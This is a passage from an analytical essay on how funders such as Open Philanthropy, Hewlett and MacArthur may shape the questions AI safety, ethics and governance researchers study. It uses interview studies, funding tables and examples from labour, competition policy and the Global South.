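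Some evidence suggests that training has not produced a single view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how advanced AI might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with goals of its own, but opposition to such views was greater than expected, and the experts were split on many important questions. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and all of them worked on AI safety, so they may have disagreed about the danger but agreed that it was the right subject to study.

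### Avoiding what a funder dislikes

Researchers who avoid a subject to please a funder are hard to detect, because there is no paper to count. The closest evidence is from nuclear policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) surveyed the funding of 45 leading think tanks and interviewed people in the field. Practically all of the think tanks had accepted money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on them for deterrence. The study concluded that this money had real effects on intellectual freedom.

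Nearly every think tank took such money, so the researchers had no independent group to compare them with, and their conclusion depends heavily on the interviews. The researchers also had their own position on funding. In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, they called for more openness about it and noted that the programme Pelopidas founded in Paris refuses money from parties with a stake in nuclear weapons. Still, interviews may be the only way to learn about studies that never happened. No similar study of foundation grantees in AI governance appears to exist.

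Money from companies is the closest parallel to the nuclear case. In 2019, Ochigame accused AI ethics researchers of serving companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) looked at all 17 position papers on AI's ethical or social effects in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten had at least one author who had received money from a large technology company at some point. A past award or consulting job does not show that the company influenced the paper, but the proportion of papers with such ties shows how hard it would be to find experts without them.

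Foundations usually gain nothing from a particular finding, unless they own shares in AI companies. But a grantee that depends heavily on one foundation, as GovAI does on Open Philanthropy, can worry about losing that funding. Confidential interviews with former GovAI staff, or early drafts of its grant applications, might show whether anyone there dropped a project for that reason.

### Three funders and three grantees

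A simple check is to compare a funder's stated priorities with what a grantee studied before and after the grant. The table shows this comparison for three funders, one concerned with catastrophic risk, one with security and one with ethics.

| Funder and its priority | Grantee | Subjects before | Subjects after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: catastrophic risk from transformative AI | Dafoe's group, later GovAI | The global politics of AI | China's AI strategy, rules for the most capable models, biological attacks, AI and productivity |
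| Hewlett Foundation: the lasting consequences of cybersecurity policy | Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | None, because the centre was new | Cybersecurity, then AI security and safety standards |
| MacArthur Foundation: technology in the public interest | Gebru, who founded DAIR | Bias in facial recognition | AI's harms to marginalised groups |

Dafoe and Gebru both look like cases of selection, since each had chosen a subject before the grant and used the money to build a group around it. Open Philanthropy supported the Berkeley centre's move into AI, which Hewlett had not planned, so Open Philanthropy may have affected the centre's direction more than Hewlett, its first funder, did.

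The comparison is rough. It covers three prominent grantees and describes their work in broad terms, so it would miss smaller changes. For example, someone in Dafoe's group might have studied licensing AI companies rather than breaking them up because research on licensing seemed easier to fund. To find such changes, a researcher would have to classify every publication from the grantees and from similar groups without the grant.

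### Grantees who disagreed

Open Philanthropy's main answer to the charge that it steers research is that it funds people who disagree with it and with each other. Berger and Oehlsen cite two grantees' papers on AI and biological weapons, one warning that AI could help novices and the other, from RAND, finding no substantial added risk.

Berger and Oehlsen acknowledge that the papers looked at somewhat different conditions. Both papers could be right, because an attacker needs materials, skill and a way to spread the pathogen as well as advice. But the RAND result was reassuring about one of the funder's greatest fears, so a funder that punished unwelcome findings would have had reason to object. The two papers are good evidence that grantees could reach different conclusions, but much weaker evidence that they could choose different questions, since both studied a danger already near the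 top of Open Philanthropy's list.

Another of Berger and Oehlsen's examples is less convincing. They say that Open Philanthropy held an essay contest to challenge its views on AI and gave the top prize to the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's 2023 announcement describes a separate $75,000 prize, outside the contest, for the institute's report on a forecasting tournament about existential risk. Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded the tournament. The prize shows that it was willing to reward a critic after the work was done, which is easier than funding criticism in advance.

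Berger and Oehlsen also say which policies Open Philanthropy doubts. They write that proposed rules on smaller-scale harms often seem too restrictive, and that they are "typically skeptical of regulation" that would do little about the worst risks. These views concern laws, and a funder can pay for a study of a law it dislikes. But even if the foundation rejected no proposals, a scholar who wants to design rules for automated welfare decisions would reasonably read the statement as a sign to apply elsewhere, or to present the project as being about catastrophe.

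The evidence fits a funder that strongly influenced which questions received money but left grantees fairly free in how they answered them. That is less control than critics sometimes describe, but it matters a great deal to anyone whose question was not funded.

### Labour, competition and the Global South

Labour was one such subject. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, the two projects on jobs and automation received $145,318, about 2 percent of the money. Campos and Schiff list job loss among the concerns that drove AI ethics before 2020, so a lack of interest among researchers doesn't explain this small share well. Donors worried about extinction had a clear reason to fund other work, and ethics funders paid for only a little of the work. As AI has become able to do more office work, GovAI, the Humanity AI coalition and Anthropic have begun to study its economic effects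 or offer money for research on them.

The reasons for the shortage of work on competition policy, which deals with monopolies and market power, are harder to separate. A funder who fears a race between AI companies may not want more companies in it. Donors with shares in the leading companies could also lose money if regulators broke those companies up. But part of the gap may come from how the research was counted, because experts on competition often publish in law and economics journals, which neither of the two bibliometric studies covered. Some funders do support the subject. The European AI & Society Fund (formerly the European AI Fund) lists "exposing Big Tech's grip on the AI market" among the things its 60 grantee organisations did in 2025.

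The European AI & Society Fund has evidence that outside events reduced the total funding available. Its staff interviewed 11 European foundations for *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023). The foundations reported that the war in Ukraine, the climate emergency and inflation had squeezed budgets, and that they had to fight to get a new issue like AI considered at all. This helps explain why European groups had little money, but not why the available money went to some AI topics over others.

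Little of the money spent on AI in the Global South pays for scrutiny. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI in developing countries, most of it through about a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its grants. The paper cites the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's recent $73.5 million for 144 organisations as part of the same pattern. The foundation does fund some policy work, including $500,000 in 2025 for the American Civil Liberties Union to analyse AI policy and test for online discrimination (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation).

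Funders in rich countries also like to pay for tools. In July 2025, the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others announced $1 billion over 15 years for AI that would help American public defenders, parole officers and social workers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Donors can point to a tool as a result of their funding, but if they pay for an evaluation, they may learn that the tool doesn't work.

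Donors' choices therefore explain the gap in the Global South better than a shortage of money does. Where researchers are based may also contribute, because funders tend to find grantees through people they know. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund found its grantees this way, and most of them were American. If the funders of AI in developing countries set aside 2 percent of their spending for independent evaluation, researchers would have $7 million to $12 million a year to find out whether the systems work and whom they harm.
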